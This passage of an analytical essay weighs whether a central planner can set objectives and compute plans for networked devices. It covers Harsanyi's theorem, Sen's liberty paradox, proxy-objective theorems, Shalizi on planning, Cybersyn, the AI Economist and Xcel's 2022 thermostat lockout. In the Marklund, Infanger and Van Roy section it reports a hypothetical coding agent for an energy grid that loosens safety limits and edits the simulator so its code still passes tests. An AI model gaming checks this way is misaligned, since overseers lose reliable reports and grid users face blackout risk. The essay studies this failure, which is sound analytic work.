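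$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Here $u_1$ is the first person's utility and $w_1$ is that person's weight. If the planner also favours any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

Only a sum of people's points guarantees that the planner is indifferent whenever everyone affected is. For example, Ann and Ben can either have 5 points each or toss a coin that gives the winner 10 and the loser nothing. Both expect 5 points either way, so both are indifferent, and the planner must be too. A planner who multiplied their points would break this rule, scoring the equal split at 25 and either result of the toss at 0.

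Many people would still choose the equal split, because the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. Defenders of the theorem can reply that the points already account for a second helping being worth less than the first. Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967, about fairness. If it is equally good for Ann or Ben to receive the 10 points, Harsanyi's planner sees no difference between tossing a coin and giving them to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. Planners who agree with him reject the assumption that society should rank prospects by expected utility.

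Someone who accepts every assumption of Harsanyi's theorem still has to choose the weights. The proof works just as well if Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's is 100. Doubling all of Ann's utility numbers leaves her choices unchanged but doubles her influence on the sum, so "equal" weights have no meaning until somebody fixes a common scale. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, and imagined a planner with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. But that planner has to compare Ann's life with Ben's, a comparison Arrow thought meaningless. Nobody can therefore use the theorem to show that an operator who halves the third home's points, as in the three-home example, has chosen the wrong weight.

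### How a weight chooses a plan

Goals need weights as well as people. Suppose that Plan A scores 8 on income and 4 on security, while Plan B scores 5 and 6. If income has weight $w$ and security has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

$$A: \; 8w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 4w \qquad\qquad B: \; 5w + 6(1-w) = 6 - w$$

A wins only if $4 + 4w$ is greater than $6 - w$, so $w$ must be above 0.4. A wins by 6 to 5.5 with a weight of 0.5, but B wins by 5.7 to 5.2 with a weight of 0.3. Whoever sets the weight therefore chooses the plan, and an official who has already seen the scores can pick a weight that makes their preferred plan win.

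Insisting on equal weights would not prevent this. If the security office reports its scores on a scale twice as long, A's 4 becomes 8 and B's 6 becomes 12. A now wins only if the income weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so it loses at equal weights of 0.5. The change of units has reversed the decision, even though the facts and the weights are the same.

More goals require more such choices. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, imagines a buyer who compares products on 24 criteria and has to decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. He also doubts that scores on the criteria should simply be added, since the criteria may interact.

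### Liberty against unanimity

Sen showed in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences, seemingly the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with individual liberty. His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it.

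If people decide for themselves what they read, nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to, and the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it, because the neighbour wants to. But both prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the comparisons form a cycle. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking summarises the result, a planner can't follow unanimous preferences and also let individuals decide even one pair of personal alternatives each.

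Suppose a centre controls both people's e-readers and follows their unanimous preference. It can load the book onto the prude's device against his wishes, or it can keep the book from the neighbour who wants it. No amount of computing power would let it respect both people's choices.

The trouble comes from preferences about other people's private lives. A designer could leave such preferences out of the objective, but would then have to decide which matters are private. The philosopher Robert Nozick instead proposed treating rights as limits that remove some options before anyone ranks the rest. The neighbour then reads the book and the prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, but they can still agree to it between themselves. In a network of devices, owners would keep control of some settings even when other settings would score higher on the objective. This would protect liberty by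 limiting what the centre can command, so the system would no longer fully satisfy the argument's fifth premise, that people cannot refuse.

### If nobody can find the best objective

Helbing and his co-authors claimed in their Scientific American manifesto that nobody can determine the best goal function. They asked whether society should optimise income per head or sustainability, power or peace, happiness or life expectancy. Often people learn only afterwards what would have been better. A society whose members pursue different goals can therefore cope better with surprises, and they added that this variety is as important as biodiversity.

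This argument combines a disagreement about values with ignorance about effects. The manifesto's example of hindsight is the German vaccination campaign against swine flu in 2009, after which some of those vaccinated developed narcolepsy. Hardly anyone disputed the goal of better health, but people didn't know about a side effect. More evidence can correct that kind of mistake, but it won't settle whether peace matters more than power.

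Neither problem rules out setting an objective. A city with three kilowatts for two homes has to divide the power somehow this evening, and leaving it to whoever switches on first is also a way of dividing it. Governments pass budgets every year without knowing which budget would be best. If people often learn too late what would have been better, they have good reason to keep the objective open to revision and to avoid steps they can't undo.

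If every city uses the same weights, nobody can see what other weights would have done, so reviewers have little to compare the results with, even when the weights can be revised. A centre could run trials, but it would choose which alternatives to try and how to judge them. The manifesto's argument is therefore fairly strong against one objective for the whole world, even a revisable one, but much weaker against a city that sets an objective for its own heating and reviews it every spring.

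FuturICT (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a goal function must be one-dimensional so that better and worse solutions can be compared, and that this would greatly oversimplify the world. But a function that outputs one number can have thousands of inputs, and it can make extra income count for less as people grow richer. It can't give one goal absolute priority over another when both vary continuously. If any gain in security, however small, outweighs every possible gain in income, no utility function can represent that ranking. People who think about basic rights in this way have a sound reason to object to the form of the objective, whatever its weights.

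### Pushing an incomplete objective too far

The arguments so far assume that the objective includes everything people care about. Heylighen argues that it never will, because people rely on most of their values without being aware of them and so can't write them down. If so, the question is how much harm the missing values do.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human and a robot. The human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point a gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its proxy, and the human can affect the world only through the robot.

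Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each and always stay equal, the other two share what is left, and nothing can fall below zero.

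| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves at every step, but true utility improves only at first, then falls below its starting level. A team that tested the system only during the early gains would conclude that the proxy worked.

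Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this must happen under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough. Optimizing any proxy that always increases with the attributes it includes then eventually pushes the human's utility below the chosen level, however low that level is. The conditions hold, for example, when extra amounts of each attribute matter less and less compared with what must be given up to get them.

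A real network of devices might not fit the model. Attributes don't always compete. For example, a drier bedroom can improve both health and the building. In the table, the floor at zero keeps the loss to 3.5 points. An objective may stop rewarding further gains, as a thermostat's does once the room reaches its set-point, and the theorem doesn't cover such objectives. The theorem also assumes the robot pushes its proxy as high as it can go, but a heating operator has a limited budget, and residents can open windows or complain. The model fits best when the centre is powerful and residents can do little in response.

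### Catastrophe through competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their model, a designer has a true reward function but can give the agent only a proxy. The agent knows the real environment and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

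They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result from behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A typical case is an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected result from a highly capable agent pursuing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They suppose this is far worse, because such an agent rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

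One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Its scores improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An agent taking random actions would probably never get a code change accepted.

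The main theorem gives the minimum number of bits about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $V$ is the threshold, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1, and $q$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability $p$ is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of producing any one outcome. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to single out many safe ones.

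Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need millions or billions of them, which would be hopeless. But the formula doesn't give such figures unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. With $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Nobody could write that by hand, but a computer can store it easily. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, $q$ would have to be around $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the true requirement could be much higher. The size of the danger depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

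The theorem also assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Human values aren't independent in this way, since someone who knows that a freezing flat is bad on Monday also knows that it is bad on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, but only if they also assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable. A city's engineers may also know much about what their system can do and which outcomes to guard against. The theorem rules this out by assuming that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable.

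Another of their theorems is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, for any information limit above zero, some proxy within that limit gives better results than the contemporary value, provided the agent optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable level of effort exists, but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Several goals, limits, doubt and votes

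These objections apply most strongly to a single weighted sum that a centre pursues without limit. A centre could instead keep its goals separate and discard only those plans that another plan beats on every goal. This avoids choosing weights, but it leaves both Plan A and Plan B, since each is better on one goal, and somebody still has to choose between them. Separate offices could each pursue their own goal, but they would conflict when two of them wanted to control the same radiator.

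Limits can select a plan that no set of weights would. Suppose Plan C scores 6.4 on income and 4.9 on security. B beats it at every income weight below 0.44, and A beats it at every weight above 0.36, so a weighted sum never chooses it. But if the city requires at least 6 on income and 4.5 on security, C is the only plan that qualifies. Heylighen takes a similar approach from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. In the recommendation example, a minimum of 4 for diversity and well-being would leave true utility at 19.7 instead of 14.1.

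A floor protects only the attributes someone specified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, and show that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. They admit that such a robot is hard to build, because the list of attributes to preserve is long and unknown. Limits can also conflict. If the city demands at least 7 on income and 5 on security, none of the three plans passes. Setting limits is also a form of power, although residents may find a minimum temperature easier to understand and challenge than a weight of 0.43.

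Another proposal, which Peter Eckersley made in 2018 and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, is that an AI system should always keep some uncertainty about its objective. Suppose the centre thinks the right income weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. If it averages the two, it acts as though it were sure the weight was 0.45 and chooses A, with an expected score of 5.8. If it asks the residents first, it can choose B when the weight is 0.3 and A when it is 0.6, for an average of 6.05. Uncertainty gives the centre a reason to consult people, but only if asking lowers the score by less than 0.25 points, and the reason disappears once the centre feels sure.

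Regular revision doesn't depend on the centre's doubts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human can replace the proxy at fixed intervals or switch the robot off. Each new proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. In the recommendation example, these are the attributes with the lowest scores, so the designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5, the best possible state. The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and doesn't obstruct the revision. Marklund and colleagues also expect continual updating to help, but leave the question of when it would prevent catastrophe to future work.

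The human in this model knows exactly what matters and sees everything that happens. Voters see much less, and they disagree. If they disagree only about the weight of income against security, majority voting works well, and the middle voter's weight determines which plan wins. With a third goal, cycles can return, and whoever sets the order of the votes can regain power. Majority voting also doesn't protect people who are always outnumbered. The first two homes on the power line could vote every year to halve the third home's weight, and they would gain half a kilowatt each time they won. A guaranteed minimum supply would protect the third home, as long as the same majority couldn't vote to abolish it.

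## Models, simulations and past attempts: could a centre know and compute enough?

Suppose the city's residents have agreed on an objective, including a minimum supply for every home. The heating operator still has to work out what a hundred thousand heaters should do. The calculation may take too long. The operator may also lack knowledge that only the residents have, and the residents may lie. Economists have argued about these obstacles for a century, usually with whole economies in mind. A remedy for one obstacle can leave the others in place. For example, a faster computer shortens the calculation but doesn't stop residents from lying.

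### From Mises to Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan production rationally. His argument, as summarised in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), is that common ownership of factories and machines removes the market prices planners need to compare production plans. For example, a city can make flats warmer by burning more gas or fitting thicker insulation. The first plan uses more fuel and the second uses more labour and glass wool, and without prices as a common unit, nobody can say which is cheaper.

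Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, accepted in 1936 that planners need prices but thought they could find them by trial and error. His planning board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything left over, as the centre did for the three homes on the power line.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate such prices. According to C4SS, an anarchist think tank, he developed linear programming in 1939 while planning production for the plywood industry. The method maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a mill needs equal numbers of thick and thin sheets. Its old machine can make 10 thick or 20 thin sheets an hour, and its new one can make 30 of either. If each machine makes equal numbers of both, the mill produces about 21.7 of each an hour. If the old machine makes only thin sheets, and the new one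 spends fifty minutes of every hour on thick sheets and ten on thin, the mill produces 25 of each.

The solution also gives shadow prices, which show how much the objective would improve with a little more of each scarce thing. Here a thick sheet and a thin sheet are worth the same. A manager who knew only that would choose thin sheets for the old machine without being ordered to.

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that nobody has the figures to put into such a calculation. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, reconstructs his argument in five parts. The relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. Conditions also change, so a report may be out of date before the centre acts on it. Market prices avoid this problem by summarising what people need to know. A builder who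 sees the price of copper rise will use less of it without knowing that a mine has closed. Lastly, prices do this only where institutions such as competition and property rights exist.

Hayek's argument leaves room for some central calculation. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, distinguish where information is held from where it is processed. In an election, millions of voters hold the information and one commission counts the votes. This works because voters can record their preference on a ballot paper, whereas a heating engineer would find it harder to communicate a sense that a boiler is about to fail.

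### How long a plan takes to compute

The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how the work of planning grows with the size of the economy. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered a linear program with $n$ variables and $m$ constraints. The best algorithms he knew of guarantee an answer, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, in a number of steps proportional to

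$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, the work grows as $n^{3.5}$. Doubling the size of the problem then multiplies the work by about 11, and a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million different products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. In 2012 a good program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places there would be 12 billion variables, and the computer would need roughly a thousand years.

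The thousand-year figure is much less certain than the growth rate behind it. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, because both computers and algorithms had improved. Another improvement of that size would reduce the thousand years to about twelve minutes, but it isn't guaranteed. The formula also gives an upper limit for any linear program, and problems with a convenient structure can take much less time. If the thousand places were independent of one another, the computer could solve their planning problems one by one in about 17 minutes in total.

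Shalizi doubted that an economy would split up so neatly, because every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour. If planners ignored these connections and gave each part of the economy its own computer, each computer would act much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would be similar to those in a market.

A rougher plan saves little time. The work grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so accepting an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. Calculating the best prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as calculating the best plan. A centre can avoid this calculation by adjusting prices as it watches demand, but only because households and firms do much of the calculating, and it has to wait for them to respond. Shalizi also cites the economist Rob Axtell, who showed that people trading in pairs can reach stable prices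 in time that grows only as $n^2$. The result depends on the path they take, so it might not suit a planner with a particular objective.

Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder to solve. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so halving the passengers doesn't halve the cost. The planner therefore has to decide whether to run each route at all, and 50 possible routes give over a million billion combinations. Nobody has a general method for solving such problems quickly. High fixed costs also undermine the claim that markets find the best outcome, since they tend to produce monopolies.

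In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to readers' comments, Shalizi wrote that Kantorovich's kind of planning works if the planners have good data, a clear objective and a sufficiently limited problem. Faster computers keep increasing the size of problem that can be solved, and the heating operator's is probably already small enough. One setting an hour for each of a hundred thousand flats makes 2.4 million variables a day, a fifth of what a desktop computer could handle in 2012. Heaters that must be either off or above a minimum power would make the problem harder, for the same reason as the flights.

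### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Some of Shalizi's readers objected that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that central planning is tractable. Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in a 1993 book, *Towards a New Socialism*, that modern computers could plan an economy product by product. Cockshott's method, published in 1990, starts from a table of how much of each product goes into making every other. Most products need only a few of the others, so nearly all the entries are zero and a computer can skip them.

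Suppose people want 100 tonnes each of coal and steel. Making a tonne of steel uses half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel. The planner first guesses that 100 tonnes of each should be produced. That would use up 50 tonnes of coal and 10 of steel, so the second guess is 150 and 110. The third is 155 and 115, and further rounds approach 157.9 and 115.8. The planner can stop as soon as the error is small enough.

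With this method, doubling the number of products only doubles the work. For 12 billion products with 100 inputs each, one round takes 1.2 trillion multiplications, or 20 minutes on a machine that does a billion a second. In a test, Fernández Salguero reports running 90 rounds on a table of 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

Shalizi replied that this solves an easier problem. The method calculates what a plan requires after somebody has decided how much of each good to make and how to make it. If a mill can also make steel from scrap and electricity, the table doesn't show which process is better. That depends on what else the economy could do with the coal and the electricity, and therefore on the values that linear programming is meant to find. A planner would have to repeat the quick calculation many times while searching for a good plan. Shalizi had read Cockshott's 1990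 paper but not the book, and he acknowledged that later papers state the full problem but don't work out how long it takes to solve.

He was right about the difference between the two calculations, so the sparse table doesn't refute his estimate. The table would still be very useful to a less ambitious centre, because a planner who keeps last year's production methods and changes only the quantities mostly needs to add things up.

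### Traffic lights

In *Google as God?*, Helbing claimed, without giving data, that supercomputers cannot even optimise a big city's traffic lights in real time, because the computation needed grows explosively with the size and complexity of the system. If each of 100 junctions can give green to one of two directions, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations at any moment, and the centre also has to plan for the following minutes. But a program doesn't have to try every combination, and lights at opposite ends of a city barely affect each other.

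Helbing's earlier work with the traffic engineer Stefan Lämmer suggests that a city can manage traffic well without finding the exact optimum. In their design, a controller at each junction predicts the traffic about to arrive and gives green to the direction where this will save the most waiting. A second rule keeps traffic on side streets from waiting too long. They reported that waits in simulations of part of Dresden were shorter than under the city's existing control.

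The result supports Helbing's preference for local decisions, but it also weakens his argument against central ones. If good timing doesn't have to be optimal, a centre that can't find the optimum might still run the lights well. A city could also set the waiting limit for side streets centrally.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Collecting data is slow even when nobody hides anything. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about Soviet planning, reports one researcher's complaint that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data. Hayek raised a harder problem, which is that some knowledge never becomes data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could change this by recording what only local people used to know and by helping a centre process more of it.

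Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's slides on the paper model a headquarters and a local entrepreneur, who might be a café manager. The model has two assets, the premises and the knowledge of how to run them, and each is useless without the other. The parties first settle who owns what. Each then puts in effort that a contract can't specify, such as getting to know the customers or improving the company's systems, and then they bargain over the return. Someone who owns both assets could carry on alone, which gives them a stronger bargaining position and a reason to put in more effort.

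Suppose each unit of the manager's effort adds 4 points to the joint return, and each unit of headquarters' effort adds 8. A party that owned both assets could work alone and earn half as much per unit of its effort. Each party receives what it could earn alone plus half of what cooperation adds, and loses $x^2/2$ points for $x$ units of effort.

| Ownership | Manager's effort | Headquarters' effort | Joint return after costs |
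|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns both | 3 | 4 | 31.5 |
| Headquarters owns the premises, manager keeps the knowledge | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Headquarters owns both | 2 | 6 | 36 |

As long as the manager's knowledge can't be transferred, the best arrangement is for the manager to own the premises too. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the third arrangement becomes possible and gives the highest return. But centralisation isn't always worthwhile, even when knowledge can be transferred. If the 4 and the 8 are swapped, so that the manager's effort matters more, manager ownership yields 36 and headquarters ownership yields 31.5.

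In the slides, AI makes knowledge transferable by digitising what people can already explain, capturing skills they can't, and discovering patterns that no person knew. A headquarters with many branches can process only a limited number, $K$, of these bodies of knowledge. Better search and a larger working memory raise $K$, so more branches come under central ownership where that is the better arrangement.

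Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. The evidence in the slides includes rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities, but mergers and economies of scale can produce the same trend without AI. In another of their examples, a product manager at a start-up built his own analytics system instead of asking a data team, which looks more like decentralisation within the company.

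In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could have the opposite effect. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has its own hard-to-explain knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while its branches often follow a written manual. If AI makes the headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Cheap AI may also spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of the firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

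That last doubt matters most for a whole society. In the model, the parties choose whichever ownership gives the highest joint return, but a state that collects knowledge by law could centralise even where doing so lowers the return. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept that some skills may stay hard to codify, especially physical ones and those for rare situations, and that an AI economy could remain partly decentralised. But they say it could still be far more centralised than today's, and mention emerging evidence that single AI agents beat complex teams. In the comparison of 260 agent configurations described earlier, whether a single agent did better depended on the task.

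Centralising knowledge may also reduce how much new knowledge people produce. In the café example, the manager's effort falls from 3 to 2 when headquarters takes over. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a related effect. People who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own situation and add a little to what the community knows. An AI agent's recommendations can replace that effort, and the community then loses the contribution. A centre could therefore have excellent records of what engineers knew last year while fewer engineers learn anything new.

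The centre must also know what people want. Shalizi argued that no planner could hold real preferences about millions of goods in thousands of places, so planners would make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, and those details also involve value judgements. A dictator would have the same problem, because a dictator is only one person. A top-level actor with a very broad objective would leave many choices to whoever turns that objective into instructions.

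### Getting honest reports

Economists have a partial answer to people who lie to planners about their resources and abilities, a problem to which Shalizi thought mathematics had no good answer. It is to charge each participant for the loss its report causes others. Fernández Salguero credits this idea to William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Clarke's version works in the earlier example of two homes sharing three kilowatts, where A gains 10 points from its first kilowatt and 6 from its second, and B gains 9 and then 4. If both are honest, B gets one kilowatt and pays nothing, because A would have used only two anyway.

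Suppose B claims its second kilowatt is worth 7. The centre moves a kilowatt from A to B, and A loses 6 points. B has to pay 6 points for a kilowatt worth only 4 to it, so lying leaves B worse off. The method assumes that homes can pay in the same points they use to measure benefit, and that they don't collude. It also gives more power to people for whom the payment is a small sacrifice.

A centre can check reports instead. Fernández Salguero describes a simulation with 1,500 participants who either reported their needs honestly or exaggerated them by 15% to 140%. The rule penalised reports that differed from an audit signal, and penalised them further if the gap exceeded 24%. Lying reduced the average participant's score by 0.67, and the audit caught 91% of the exaggerations. But the rule relies on an audit signal that is already close to the truth and that nobody can corrupt. The simulation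 also had everybody lie at once, so their exaggerations largely cancelled out when the centre divided the supply.

A lone liar can do better under the same formula by exaggerating slightly. For a participant with an average need, an exact audit signal and honest neighbours, an honest report scores 1. Exaggerating by 50% scores about 0.83, but exaggerating by 20% stays below the threshold and scores about 1.18. Fernández Salguero argues more generally that a proper test would let each participant look for its most profitable lie.

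Connected devices reduce this problem where the centre needs a physical measurement. A thermostat can supply the temperature without anyone having to report it, although its owner can still distort the reading by putting it next to an open window. It can't detect that someone in the flat has just come home from hospital. The centre has to ask about that, and the resident may give a false answer or prefer not to tell.

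### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to use computers to help manage state-owned industry. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed the system, Project Cybersyn, which gathered production figures from factories and used statistical tests to find unusual ones. Fernández Salguero, drawing on the historian Eden Medina, describes a system in which many sites collected data, selected problems went up to higher levels, and people made the decisions. People within the enterprises were also meant to participate.

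Cybersyn's computers helped officials decide what needed their attention. They did not operate the factories' machines or calculate the best plan for the economy, and officials still depended on managers and workers to carry out decisions. The project had political, organisational and material limits, and it ended with the military coup of 1973. It is evidence that a government could collect industrial reports with the technology of the time, but it never tested central command of devices.

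### A learned tax planner

Simulations let researchers test a central planner without trying it on a real country. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented the AI Economist, a program that learns tax policy by trial and error. A handful of simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They differ in skill, and each learns to earn more for less effort. The planner sets income tax rates and shares out the revenue equally. It learns to raise a single social score, equality multiplied by productivity.

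Its taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over those from a well-known economic formula. The workers also learned to avoid some tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This shows that a centre can find a good policy while the people it taxes adapt, at least when it can restart the economy as often as it likes. A real government can't restart its economy, and the researchers chose the score themselves.

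### A planner against two markets

Fernández Salguero's 2026 benchmark simulates something closer to a whole economy. Each simulated world has 150 industrial sectors, ten regions, seven groups of people with different needs, and 140 firms. The planner's demand figures are off by about 3% on average. It calculates each sector's output from an input table like the one for coal and steel, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds, and prices rise when demand exceeds supply. A stronger version, the "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger reserves.

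A separate part of the program then scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, rights violations and environmental damage. Lower scores are better. The program combines the scores using 25 different sets of weights, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one set of values.

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, ten training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
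| Mean loss, five further worlds | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Mean loss, 100 additional worlds | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 0.0767 | 0.7806 | 0.6721 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every world and under every set of weights. A search program varied ten kinds of disruption, such as cyberattacks and corruption, to look for conditions in which the planner would do worse than the meta-market. It found none, but where industrial capacity was already short, it brought the planner's loss to 96% of the meta-market's under one set of weights. The search took only 18 steps in each type of world, so it could easily have missed a worse case.

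Fernández Salguero warns that these results do not show that planning would work better in a real economy. The program assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors at random, and in a typical world about 59 sectors get no firm. No firm can enter an empty sector, however high the price rises, but the planner sets a production target for every sector. Much of the unmet demand in the simulated markets therefore comes from how the program distributes firms.

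The planner and the firms also face different production problems. The planner uses the input table, but the firms never have to buy the inputs it lists. That could make production too easy for the firms, but it also means they can't respond when a shortage in one sector is about to reach another. The scoring program counts all of the planner's output as available to consumers, including goods that other industries will use up. In the coal and steel example, this would be like delivering all 157.9 tonnes of coal to households.

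The simulation gives the planner much of what Hayek said no planner could have. The planner receives the true input table, every sector's capacity and a summary of hidden local information. It also has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods toward 94% of demand, and the score gives extra weight to shortages of those goods. Neither simulated market has a comparable rule, although real market economies use strategic reserves and emergency purchases. The worlds meant to test the planner on new conditions mostly come from the same families as the training worlds.

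Fernández Salguero didn't measure how much of the planner's lead comes from each advantage. He proposes giving both sides the same technology, letting firms enter empty sectors, and testing features such as reserves separately from the choice between a planner and a market. Until someone runs these tests, the benchmark mainly shows that a planner with good data and a rule for essential goods can outperform a market without enough firms.

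The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does. The search for failures included a penalty for such violations, but it could never find any. Fernández Salguero proposes making them result from decisions within the simulation, such as intrusive surveillance, discriminatory rationing or refusing people an appeal.

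## Experience with devices commanded from one place

Companies and governments that already run large numbers of devices can violate people's rights, which Fernández Salguero's simulated planner cannot, so their record is better evidence about power than a benchmark. However, each case involves only one kind of device or software.

### Thermostats in Colorado

On a Tuesday at the end of August 2022, the energy company Xcel locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes how Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside. The thermostat showed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

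According to Xcel, these customers had all joined AC Rewards, a programme that paid them $100 at the start and $25 a year for letting the company adjust their thermostats. For the programme's first six years, customers could override every adjustment. Xcel removed that option this time because an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. The company has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, Boston 25 News reports, so the lock affected fewer than 2% of them.

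Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for the same programme in Minnesota let customers opt out of adjustments called "voluntary events", though the company might remove those who did so too often. Customers could not opt out of "mandatory events", which Xcel could call only after an official alert that it could no longer meet its customers' expected demand. They also agreed not to tamper with the thermostat, and Xcel could change the terms at any time.

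Most people could leave without penalty after a year. But Xcel owned the free thermostats for the first two years, and if people who had accepted one left during that time, the company could charge them for the device and its installation, or for removing it.

Talarico said he had no idea Xcel could lock him out. In a follow-up report by Denver7, another customer, Thomas Nunley, said he had never joined the programme but found his thermostat locked. Xcel maintained that customers sign up for such programmes voluntarily. Its vice president Emmett Romine agreed the company should improve its communication, and said it might use the programmes more often if the heat continued.

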